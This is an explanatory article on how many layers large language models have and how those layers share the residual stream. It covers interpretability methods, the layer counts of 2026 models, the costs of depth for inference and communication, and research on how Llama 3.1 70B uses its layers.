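# Depth in large language models: how many layers they have and how the layers share the residual stream

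## What a layer does and what the residual stream carries

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and it passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The layers have the same basic structure, but each normally has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Depth is the number of layers. Meta's Llama 3 models come in sizes with 32, 80 and 126 layers, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

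More layers should allow a longer chain of reasoning steps, since each layer can build on the results of the layers below it. It is less clear whether trained models use their layers this way. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) considers whether deeper models combine intermediate results into computations that shallow models cannot perform, or spread the same kinds of computation over more layers. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of what one layer does and how it passes its results to the next.

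### Tokens, vectors and the two sublayers

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and on a sample of English text one token covers 3.94 characters on average. The model first looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In the 70B model (70 billion weights), each vector has 8,192 entries, a number called the width. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps for each token. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream.

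A layer consists of two sublayers. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It contains several heads that work in parallel (64 in the 70B model). In the standard design, a head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three much shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including the current one. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, which determine how much information the head takes from each position. The head uses these weights to average the values, which contain the information to be moved, and a fourth matrix maps the average back to full width.

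The feed-forward sublayer works within a single position. Its textbook form is

W2 · σ(W1 · h + b1) + b2

where h is the vector, W1 and W2 are weight matrices, b1 and b2 are constant offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function such as "replace negative numbers by zero". W1 expands the vector, to 28,672 numbers in the 70B model, and W2 compresses the result back to 8,192. Each of the 28,672 numbers in the middle is a neuron. Llama 3 uses a gated variant in which every neuron multiplies two readings of the vector, but the expansion and compression are the same.

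Attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward sublayers often transform features and retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers have observed this tendency in trained models, but the only part of it that the architecture enforces is that feed-forward sublayers have no access to other positions.

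### The update equation

Write h(l) for the residual stream that enters layer l, a(l) for what the attention sublayer adds, and m(l) for what the feed-forward sublayer adds. Then

a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = FeedForward(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

The sum a(l) + m(l) is the layer's update. The feed-forward sublayer runs second, so its input already includes what attention has just added.

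Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. In the equations, it rescales only the copy that a sublayer reads, and the stream itself passes on unscaled. This design is called pre-norm. According to a comparison of model settings in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), Llama and Microsoft's Phi models use exactly this form, while Google's Gemma 2 also normalises each sublayer's output.

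Because every layer only adds, the recursion unrolls into one long sum. For a model with L layers, numbered from 0,

h(L) = h(0) + a(0) + m(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L−1) + m(L−1)

The final state h(L) of an 80-layer model is therefore the embedding plus 160 sublayer outputs. To make a prediction, the model normalises h(L) and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, which gives one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

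Because the residual stream is a sum, we can ask what each term contributes to the answer. The first term, the embedding, contributes even without any layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a model with no layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. The best such a model can do is learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". Every deeper model has the same direct path. The terms are not independent, though, since a(40) depends on everything that the first 40 layers have written.

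### Why the addition makes deep stacks trainable

Before residual connections, adding layers often made networks worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared image classifiers with 20 and 56 layers, both without residual connections, and the deeper one had higher error even on the images it had trained on. In principle, a 56-layer network could match the 20-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 36 pass their input through unchanged, but training failed to find that solution or anything as good.

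To fix this, they let each block of two or three weight layers learn only the difference between its input and the desired output, then added the input back. If a block has nothing to contribute, training only has to push its weights towards zero. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error of plain networks from 27.94 to 28.54 percent. With the input added back, the same change lowered the error from 27.88 to 25.03 percent, and the team went on to train a network of 152 layers.

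A second paper by the same group supplied the mathematics. Training adjusts weights by means of gradients, which measure how the training error E changes when some quantity inside the network changes a little. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, applied the chain rule to the unrolled sum. In the notation above, and leaving out matrix details,

dE/dh(l) = dE/dh(L) × (1 + d/dh(l) [sum of all updates from layer l onward])

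The 1 comes from the identity path, which carries h(l) to the top of the stack without passing through any weights. The gradient at the top therefore also reaches layer l directly, even if the weights in between are tiny. In a plain network without this path, the gradient is a long product of matrices that can shrink towards zero or grow very large.

The 2016 experiments tested this in a 110-layer network with 54 residual blocks by multiplying the identity path by 0.5 in every block. This shrinks the direct term to 0.5⁵⁴, roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, and the network failed to train properly. Halving the updates as well allowed it to train, but its error was 12.35 percent, against 6.61 percent for the intact version. The position of the normalisation also mattered. Placing it on the stream, after the addition, raised the error to 8.17 percent, while moving both the normalisation and the non-linear function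 in front of the weights lowered it to 6.37 percent. Pre-norm language models follow the second arrangement.

The gradient argument does not fully explain the original failure. In 2015 the same group checked the gradients in their plain networks and found them healthy in size, because those networks already normalised the signal between layers. They thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause and suspected very slow convergence instead. We can safely conclude that a clean additive path makes deep networks much easier to train, and that the 1 in the equation is a large part of the reason.

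### The stream as a shared channel

The addition that helps training also determines how layers pass information to one another. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no computation itself and carries all the information passed between layers.

Suppose a component in some layer writes the number c along a direction w by adding c·w to the stream. A later component reads along a direction r by taking the dot product of r with the stream. The write changes that reading by c × (r·w), which is zero if r and w are at right angles and exactly c if they are the same unit vector. This change doesn't depend on the distance between the layers, so layer 70 can read what layer 3 wrote as easily as what layer 69 wrote, apart from the rescaling by Norm. Elhage and colleagues generalise r·w to whole matrices by multiplying a later layer's input weights by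 an earlier layer's output weights. They call the product "virtual weights" because it acts like a direct connection between the two layers, even if they are far apart.

What a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. In principle, a component can easily do this by reading the value c along a direction w and writing −c·w. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in trained models, such as neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, but noted that such neurons may delete information only in some circumstances.

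A head reads and writes only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so many pairs of heads can use separate parts and never interact. *Talking Heads* provides evidence that early layers in trained language models write features into small subspaces that later layers read. One of these subspaces in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has only three dimensions.

A layer receives the sum of earlier outputs, with no labels showing which layer produced which part. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) stress in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* that an early layer's output is still present in the total, but a later layer cannot retrieve it separately. For this reason, some 2026 models replace the plain sum with several parallel streams or with a learned choice among earlier outputs. Single entries of the stream also have no fixed meaning. Rotating all the vectors, along with every matrix that reads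 or writes them, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the meaningful units are directions.

### Continuing a repeated phrase

A small made-up model shows how two layers can work together through the stream. Its vocabulary has three words, "red", "fox" and "ran", in that order, and its stream has nine entries. The first three entries record the current token, the middle three the previous token, and the last three the prediction for the next token. For readability, each direction is a single entry, unlike in real models. The text so far is "red fox ran red", and the sensible continuation is "fox".

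| Position | Token | After the embedding | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 100 000 000 | 100 000 000 | 100 000 000 |
| 2 | fox | 010 000 000 | 010 100 000 | 010 100 000 |
| 3 | ran | 001 000 000 | 001 010 000 | 001 010 000 |
| 4 | red | 100 000 000 | 100 001 000 | 100 001 010 |

Layer 1 contains a previous-token head. At each position, it puts its attention weight on the position just before and copies the first three entries of that position's vector into the middle three entries of the current one. The vector at position 2 now encodes both its own token, "fox", and the token before it, "red".

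The head in layer 2 takes its query from the first three entries of the current position and its keys from the middle three entries of all positions. At position 4 the query is 100, for "red". The keys at positions 1 to 4 are 000, 100, 010 and 001, so the dot products are 0, 1, 0 and 0. If the head's weights scale these scores up enough, softmax puts almost all the attention on position 2. The head takes its value from the first three entries there, 010 for "fox", and writes it into the last three entries at position 4. The unembedding reads those entries and predicts "fox".

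Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in small trained transformers and named the second head an induction head. The first head must be in an earlier layer than the second. In layer 1 the stream at position 2 records only "fox", so a head that matches "red" can find the earlier "red" but not the word that followed it. The one-layer models in their study learned a cruder method, raising the probability of words that had already occurred wherever those words would be plausible. A second layer that could not read the first layer's output would only have added more heads of the cruder type.

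The researchers tested the mechanism on a random token sequence repeated three times, where general knowledge of language doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. When there is no earlier occurrence, these heads put their attention weight on a start marker and add almost nothing. The models in these tests had one or two layers and no feed-forward sublayers. The researchers also report many induction heads in large models, built on the same connection to a previous-token head.

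### How much fits into the stream

In the nine-entry model, every fact has its own entries, but a real model has too few entries for that. Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so it cannot have a separate entry even for each possible current token.

The neurons make the shortage worse. The 70B model has 80 layers with 28,672 feed-forward neurons each, for a total of 2,293,760, or 280 per dimension of the residual stream. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists the same width and feed-forward size for Llama 3.1 70B, and 64 attention heads per layer with 128 dimensions each, so the heads add another 80 outputs per dimension across all layers. The 8B model, with 32 layers, has 112 neurons per dimension, and the 405B model, with 126 layers, has about 410. Each layer in these models adds between 3.25 and 3.5 neurons per dimension, so the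 crowding comes almost entirely from depth. Widening the stream relieves the crowding only if the feed-forward sublayers widen by a smaller factor, and in practice they widen by nearly the same factor.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studies how small networks can represent more features than they have dimensions, which it calls superposition. The features share the space by using directions that are nearly at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present. Because of this interference, superposition works best when few features are present at once.

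Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, derive a limit on this for features that a layer can both write and read linearly. Suppose at most k of m possible features are present at a time, and the total reading error must stay below ε. In the worst case, the k interfering terms all have the same sign and add up, so each can be at most ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is on the order of √(log m / d). Keeping this below ε/k requires a width on the order of k² · log m, for a fixed ε. Garg and colleagues also prove that no arrangement of directions can do much better. The number of features a model can store may thus grow exponentially with width, while the number it can use at once grows only with about the square root of width. The square root of 8,192 dimensions is about 90, but the theorem leaves out constants, so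 this is not an estimate of how many features Llama can use at once.

Trained models appear to use this room. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites the millions of interpretable features that researchers extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model whose width is orders of magnitude smaller than the number of features. The exact count is uncertain because the extraction method has known faults, and can duplicate features or split one feature into several. Barez and colleagues consider superposition a well-supported hypothesis but also list cases in which models represent information in ways that no single direction captures.

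### Looking inside: the logit lens and ablation

Since every layer adds to the same vector, one can stop anywhere in the stack and ask what the model would predict if the remaining layers did nothing. This is the logit lens, which a writer on the forum LessWrong introduced under the name Nostalgebraist. It applies the final output step to an intermediate state:

prediction at layer l = softmax(Unembedding · Norm(h(l)))

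At position 4 of the nine-entry model after layer 1, the last three entries are zero, so the lens gives each word a probability of one third. After layer 2 it gives "fox". Layer 1 has already done half the computation by recording the previous tokens, but the lens does not show this because the record lies along directions that the unembedding does not read. An uninformative result at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the early layers are idle. Later variants try to correct for this. The tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, and the Jacobian lens estimates how a change at layer l would alter the final state, averaged over many prompts. Barez and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens still works poorly near both ends of the stack. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 its readings are most informative between about 38 and 92 percent of the depth.

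Ablation measures how much a model depends on a component. The experimenter replaces the component's output with zero or with its average over many other texts, then runs the model again and records what changes. To ablate a whole layer s, the experimenter sets h(s+1) = h(s), so the residual stream skips the layer. Csordás and colleagues ablate layers this way and compare the final probabilities and the updates of all later layers with those of the normal run.

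In the nine-entry model, skipping layer 1 leaves the middle entries empty. The induction head then finds no match, and the prediction of "fox" disappears. Layer 1 never writes to the prediction entries, so its direct contribution to the output is zero, even though ablation shows that the answer depends on it.

An unchanged output after an ablation is weaker evidence, because the component may be useless or another part of the model may supply the same information. Barez and colleagues give this warning about removing information from a model's internal states, and it applies equally to whole layers. For example, if layer 1 had a second previous-token head that wrote the same record, removing the first would look harmless. The result also depends on what replaces the removed output. If later layers never received a zero there during training, part of the damage comes from the unfamiliar input,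 and replacing the output with an average would avoid that part.

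## How many layers current models have, and how they are counted

Most large models released in 2026 have between 30 and 95 layers, fewer than the 126 in Meta's largest Llama 3 model from 2024. The number of parameters (weights) in a model is a poor guide to its depth. Cohere's Command A+ has 218 billion parameters and 32 layers, while Cisco's Antares 1B has 1 billion parameters and 40 layers.

Part of the explanation is a design called mixture of experts (MoE). In most layers of an MoE model, many small feed-forward networks, called experts, replace the single large one, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of these layers. The router picks 16 of them for each token, and two additional shared experts process every token. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but only 104 billion are active, meaning they are used to process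 a given token. In a dense model, one without experts, practically all parameters are active.

### Layer counts of sixteen models

All the models below date from 2026 except Llama 3 70B. A dash means that the table's sources do not list the width.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Width | Width ÷ layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8T | 104B | 93 | 7,168 | 77 |
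| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6T | 49B | 61 | 7,168 | 118 |
| Trillion-parameter model of October 2026 | Mistral | 1T | 52B | 72 | – | – |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975B | 41B | 66 | – | – |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816B | 42B | 62 | 8,192 | 132 |
| Hy4 | Tencent | 770B | 49B | 78 | – | – |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | 744B | 40B | 78 | 6,144 | 79 |
| Step-5 Preview | StepFun | 600B | 27B | 92 | – | – |
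| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 428B | 23B | 60 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 284B | 13B | 43 | 4,096 | 95 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 218B | 25B | 32 | – | – |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral | 119B | 6.6B | 36 | – | – |
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 70B | all | 80 | 8,192 | 102 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31B | all | 60 | – | – |
| Granite 4.1 30B | IBM | 30B | all | 64 | 4,096 | 64 |
| Antares 1B | Cisco | 1B | all | 40 | – | – |

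The Kimi K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, and the DeepSeek figures from the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows AI hardware, found GLM-5's 78 layers and width of 6,144 in its configuration file, which software reads to build the model. The Llama figures come from Meta's paper. All other rows come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026), a collection of diagrams and specifications for models whose weights are public.

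The released weights of Kimi K3 provide another check on its layer count. The model stores one learned vector for each sublayer and one for the final output, and these vectors help it choose among earlier layers' outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports 187 vectors, which matches 93 layers with two sublayers each, plus one vector for the final output.

Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek V4 Pro have almost the same number of layers, although DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 50 times as many parameters. Their active parameter counts are much closer, at 31 and 49 billion. But depth follows active parameters only loosely. Command A+ and Step-5 Preview have similar active parameter counts, but one has nearly three times as many layers as the other.

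### What counts as a layer

A layer usually means one attention sublayer plus one feed-forward sublayer, but some developers count differently. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, is listed as having 108 layers. According to Raschka, these are 12 attention sublayers, 48 Mamba-2 sublayers and 48 expert sublayers, each counted as a layer. Mamba-2 moves information between positions, as attention does, but reads the text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. The model therefore has 60 sublayers that move information between positions and 48 that process each position separately, so the usual definition would give it between 48 and 60 layers. Counted NVIDIA's way, Llama 3 70B would have 160 layers.

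A configuration file can mislead in the same way. The file for ZAYA1-8B, a small model from Zyphra, has 80 entries that alternate between attention and experts, so the model has 40 layers. Meituan's 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat model has 38 blocks, but each contains two attention sublayers, for a total of 76. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same total size and 61 layers, so LongCat looks much shallower when blocks are counted but deeper when attention sublayers are counted.

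Layer counts also normally leave out prediction layers, which sit beside the main stack and guess tokens further ahead. The main stack can then check these guesses together, which speeds up text generation. Step-5 Preview has three prediction layers in addition to its 92 main layers. GLM-5 has one, and its developers have published inconsistent totals. A table in their technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), lists 3 layers with ordinary feed-forward sublayers, 75 with experts and 1 prediction layer. That makes 78 layers, or 79 with the prediction layer, but the total in the main text is 80. Since the configuration file has 78, the 80 is probably a rounded figure or a slip.

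In some models, the number of layers a token passes through depends on the token. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each. It uses 8 billion active parameters to read the prompt and 16 billion to generate text, which suggests that most prompt tokens pass through only the encoder's 20 layers while generated tokens pass through all 40.

Looped transformers run some of their layers more than once with the same weights, so they need two counts, one of distinct layers and one of layer applications. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, announced on 23 November 2026, runs 28 layers twice, according to the Japanese news report *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (Mynavi News, 2026). Raschka reports that 26 layers run once, then 28 run twice, then 24 run once. The model therefore has 78 distinct layers, but each token passes through 106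 layer applications (26 + 56 + 24). Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini has 24 distinct layers and 48 applications, because its middle 12 layers run three times.

Reusing layers in a loop also gives a model two active parameter counts. A token in Inkling 2 Mini uses 3.4 billion different weights, but counting each weight every time it is used gives 5.4 billion. The number of distinct layers determines how much memory the weights need, while the number of layer applications determines how long a token takes to process and how many steps the model can chain together.

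### From 6 layers to 126, and back to 93

The Transformer that Google researchers introduced in 2017 had 6 layers in its encoder, which read a sentence, and 6 in its decoder, which wrote the translation. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL had 48 layers in 2019, and GPT-3 had 96 layers and 175 billion parameters in 2020. Llama 3.1 405B had 126 layers in 2024, but depth stopped growing after that. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but three fewer layers, and no 2026 model in Raschka's collection has more than 93 distinct layers by the usual definition.

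Developers differ in whether their newer models have more layers. DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, has 671 billion parameters in 61 layers, according to *SPARE* (2026), a paper on removing experts from trained models. DeepSeek V4 Pro has more than twice the parameters but the same number of layers. Z.ai went from 92 layers in GLM-4.5 to 78 in GLM-5 while doubling the parameters. Moonshot AI went from 61 layers in Kimi K2.5 to 93 in Kimi K3 and also changed how layers read the residual stream.

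The two GLM models show how experts add parameters without adding layers. Each expert has three weight matrices that connect the stream to the expert's own neurons. In GLM-5 the stream has 6,144 entries and each expert has 2,048 neurons, so

weights per expert = 3 × 6,144 × 2,048 ≈ 37.7 million

Each expert layer has 256 selectable experts and one shared expert, each with 37.7 million parameters. Across 75 such layers, that gives 257 × 75 × 37.7 million, or about 728 billion of the model's 744 billion parameters. The same calculation for GLM-4.5, which has 161 smaller experts in each of 89 layers, gives 338 billion out of 355 billion. Z.ai made each expert 1.6 times as large and put 1.6 times as many in each layer, so the total more than doubled even with fewer layers. A token uses only nine experts per layer in both models, and the active parameters rose only from 32 to 40 billion.

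The largest open models therefore use no more computation per token than older dense ones. GPT-3 used all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, while Kimi K3 uses 104 billion. This makes the stall in depth less surprising, but it does not explain why developers did not divide the same computation among more, thinner layers.

### Layers run one after another

Engineers can split the matrix multiplications of a wide layer across many chips that work at the same time, but the layers themselves must run in order, because each needs the output of the one before it. Different chips can hold different layers and process different requests simultaneously, but this does not speed up any single request. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, assumes that Z.ai reduced the depth of GLM-5 partly because layers must run in order.

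Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts the cost of depth into a formula. When several chips share each layer, they must exchange partial results several times per layer. In simplified form,

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + time to read the weights and do the arithmetic

A standard layer needs four exchanges, two in attention and two in the feed-forward sublayer, one for each matrix multiplication that has to wait for the previous one. With N chips, one exchange takes about 2 × (√N − 1) microseconds. Adding chips shortens the second term of the formula but lengthens the first, so each model runs fastest at a certain number of chips and slows down beyond it.

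Llama 3 70B has 80 layers. If it is stored at two bytes per weight on NVIDIA H100 chips, which each read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from memory, the formula gives a top speed of about 236 tokens per second (4.2 milliseconds per token), reached with about 26 chips. Doubling the depth to 160 thinner layers with the same 70 billion parameters would lower the top speed by about a third, to about 155 tokens per second (6.5 milliseconds per token), reached with about 16 chips.

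Erdil calls this version of his model crude, and it omits limits on bandwidth between chips. Still, the fastest provider on NVIDIA hardware that he cites served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second in 2024, within a factor of two of the predicted maximum.

Running attention and the feed-forward sublayer in parallel can cut the exchanges per layer from four to two, which has the same effect in the formula as halving the number of layers. Command A+ uses this arrangement, and Cohere reports similar quality and better throughput. However, the feed-forward sublayer's input no longer includes what attention adds in the same layer.

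Adding depth increases latency, but models can still use more than 100 layer applications per token. Each token in GLM-5.4 passes through 106, yet Z.ai told the press that the model generates up to 200 tokens per second at quiet times and 70 to 80 at peak hours.

### Communication between chips

Experts add a second kind of traffic between chips. An MoE model's experts are usually spread over many chips, so each expert layer has to send tokens to the chips that hold their assigned experts and then collect the results. With two rounds of communication per expert layer, a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 58 expert layers, needs 116 rounds each time it processes a batch of text, and training doubles the number, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's training software.

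Z.ai says it made GLM-5 shallower because of this traffic. At two rounds per expert layer, going from 89 to 75 expert layers reduces the rounds from 178 to 150, so chips wait for one another fewer times. The amount of data barely changes. Each round carries an amount proportional to the width, which rose from 5,120 to 6,144, so expert layers times width went from about 456,000 to 461,000.

Researchers disagree on how much this traffic slows a model down. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) covers 192 simulated set-ups for GLM-5.3, which has the same 78 layers and the same width as GLM-5. On average, communication took 16.7 times as long as computation. The study concludes that total parameters alone do not predict communication time, which depends more directly on width, layer count and how engineers divide the model among chips. DeepSeek, by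 contrast, measured less communication time than computation time within each expert layer of its V4 models. It overlapped the two, so that chips compute on one group of experts while data for the next group is in transit. This made general use 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong version without the overlap.

The simulation's average includes many poor set-ups, since the slowest took 15 times as long as the fastest, whereas DeepSeek tuned a single system. The simulated figure is therefore better evidence of the overhead in a badly arranged system than in a well-run one.

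*DeepSeek-V4* also includes a calculation relevant to the choice between wide and deep models. Let h be the width of the stream and d the number of neurons in an expert. Sending a token to an expert and back takes 3h bytes, and the expert then performs 6hd operations. That is 2d operations per byte, or 6,144 in V4 Pro. An expert with more neurons does more computation for each byte sent, which makes it easier to hide the communication time behind computation. Adding a layer does not improve this ratio, because it increases computation and communication in the same proportion.

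### Cache memory

While it generates text, a model with standard attention stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each attention sublayer has its own set, so this cache grows in proportion to both the number of layers and the length of the text. Granite 4.1 30B stores 4 KiB per token in each of its 64 layers, or 256 KiB per token in total. MiniMax M2.5 also stores 4 KiB per token in each layer, and its 62 layers bring the total to 248 KiB. At Granite's maximum length of 131,072 tokens, the cache for one conversation takes up 32 GiB.

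Newer forms of attention have weakened this reason to keep models shallow. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which summarises the earlier text in a memory of fixed size. Only the other 24 layers need a cache that grows with the text, and they store keys and values in compressed form. The cache takes up 27 KiB per token, about a tenth of Granite's, although Kimi K3 is the deepest model in the table. DeepSeek V4 Pro compresses its cache further, and the part that keeps growing takes up less than 10 KiB per token. Latency and communication limit the depth of models like these more than cache size does.

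### Width divided by layers

Dividing a model's width by its number of layers gives a rough measure of how wide it is relative to its depth. Kimi K3, with a width of 7,168 and 93 layers, has a ratio of about 77. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the same width but 61 layers, so its ratio is about 118. Among the seven rows of the table with a published width, the ratio runs from 64 for Granite 4.1 30B to 132 for Muse Spark Open. Llama 3.1 405B, with a width of 16,384, has a ratio of 130. Z.ai raised the ratio from 56 in GLM-4.5 to 79 in GLM-5.

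The ratio of width to depth is sensitive to the number of layers because most weights in a dense layer sit in matrices whose sides both grow with the width. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples the parameters, while doubling the layers only doubles them. If Granite had 128 layers and the same number of parameters, its width would be about 4,096 / √2, or 2,900, and its ratio would fall from 64 to 23. Width and depth are less tightly linked in MoE models, since a developer can also adjust the parameter count by changing the number of experts.

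The width-to-depth ratio depends on how layers are counted, just as the layer count does. If GLM-5.4 keeps the width of GLM-5, its ratio is 79 counting distinct layers and 58 counting layer applications. Developers' choices also vary too much to show which ratio is best, and finding out takes controlled training experiments.

### What closed laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish layer counts for their main commercial models. OpenAI said in its 2023 GPT-4 report that it was withholding the architecture, including the model's size, because of competition and safety. Google publishes full specifications for its open Gemma models, but these do not show what Gemini's architecture is. Research on closed models often gives layer positions only as percentages of depth, as in the Jacobian lens results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which does not reveal the total number of layers.

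According to a widely repeated 2023 leak, GPT-4 has about 120 layers and 1.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI did not confirm either number. Outsiders also cannot work out a model's depth from its speed. In Erdil's formula, a model may be slow because it has more layers, has more active parameters or runs on fewer chips.

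## Llama 3.1 70B: what each of its 80 layers adds

Csordás and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 2024 update of its 80-layer Llama 3 model, to study whether deep models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation. They ran many of the same tests on the 8B and 405B versions, on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models and on OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Many of the measurements come from only ten problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier experiments had found that models tolerate skipped or swapped layers on most tasks but not on maths, where a model should have to combine intermediate results.

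The length of a layer's update is easy to measure but means little unless compared with the length of the stream, because sublayers read the stream only after Norm has rescaled it. An update of length 1 greatly changes a stream of length 2 but barely changes one of length 50. The update's relative size tends to shrink with depth even if every layer's update has the same length.

### Why a late update looks small

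Write |h| for the length of the stream and |u| for the length of the next update. Then

|h + u|² = |h|² + 2(h·u) + |u|²

Suppose all updates have the same length |u| and unrelated directions. In 8,192 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so their dot product is roughly zero on average and the squared lengths add up. After n updates, the stream has length of about √n × |u|, and the next update is about 1/√n times as long as the stream. This shrinking share is called dilution.

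| Updates so far | Relative size of the next update | Cosine between the stream before and after it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

The last column gives the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. After 80 updates, a new one barely changes the stream's direction, even though every layer in this calculation writes something entirely new. Csordás and colleagues found similarities close to 1 between neighbouring layers of Llama 3.1 70B. They attributed this to a known tendency of the stream's vectors to cluster in one region of the space, and concluded that the updates are more informative than the states. Several later measures of effective depth still compare the states. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) object in *The Residual Stream's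 Effective Depth* that a low score on these measures results largely from accumulation and is not evidence of unused layers.

A model can avoid dilution because its later layers can learn to write longer updates. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41. If the updates were unrelated and equal in length, growth would have slowed to about 1 percent by layer 41, so the later updates must be longer or more closely aligned with the stream. Alignment makes dilution worse. If all updates pointed the same way, their lengths would add directly, and the 81st would be 1/80 as long as the stream.

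### A sudden drop near the middle

Csordás and colleagues divided the length of each layer's update in Llama 3.1 70B, a(l) + m(l), by the length of the residual stream entering that layer. They did the same for each sublayer. The ratio drops sharply near the middle of the stack, stays low through most of the second half and rises again in the last few layers.

Dilution can explain a gradual decline but not a sudden drop, because 1/√n falls only from 0.160 to 0.156 between the 39th and 41st updates. The layers on either side of the middle must therefore differ in what they write. The 8B and 405B models, with 32 and 126 layers, also drop sharply near the middle. If the early layers did a fixed amount of work that every model needs, the drop would come at about the same layer number in all three.

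The pattern is weaker in Qwen 3, whose late layers keep more of their relative size, especially in the 14B model. Qwen 3 32B is the only model in the study whose late layers contribute more than its early ones. Qwen 3 also has pre-norm layers and a residual stream, so these features alone do not explain the drop in Llama.

The relative size of an update is an imperfect measure of its importance, because its direction also matters. The unembedding scores 128,000 tokens, and the top two may be almost tied. A tiny update along the direction that separates them can then change the model's answer, while a large update has no effect if no later component uses its direction.

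### Adding, erasing and strengthening

Csordás and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each update and the residual stream it is added to. A value near 0 suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value that it erases part of what is there, and a positive value that it strengthens existing content. In Llama 3.1 70B, the early layers mostly add or erase. Near the middle, at about the same place as the drop in size, the cosine turns positive, and later layers mostly strengthen what the stream already contains. All the Llama and Qwen models they tested show a similar pattern.

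This is weaker evidence than it looks that the second half computes nothing new, because an update can have a positive cosine with the stream and still be mostly new. If the cosine is 0.3, only 0.3² = 9 percent of the update's squared length lies along the stream, and the other 91 percent is at right angles to the stream at that position. A layer could write a new feature while slightly reinforcing the stream, and the test would class the whole update as strengthening.

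Superposition also complicates the test, because features overlap slightly and a new one may have a positive or negative cosine with the stream for that reason alone. Conversely, an update that only strengthens an existing feature can look almost entirely new by this test. If the stream consists of 100 orthogonal features of equal size, a layer that doubles one of them writes an update whose cosine with the stream is only 0.1. The change of sign at the middle is a real difference between the two halves, but it doesn't show how much new information the second half writes.

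### Skipping one layer

The ablation tests avoid these problems because they measure how an update affects the rest of the model. Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and recorded the change in the output probabilities and the change in each later layer's update, relative to that update's normal length. Each result is the maximum over positions and problems, so a low value means the layer had little effect anywhere in the sample, not just on average.

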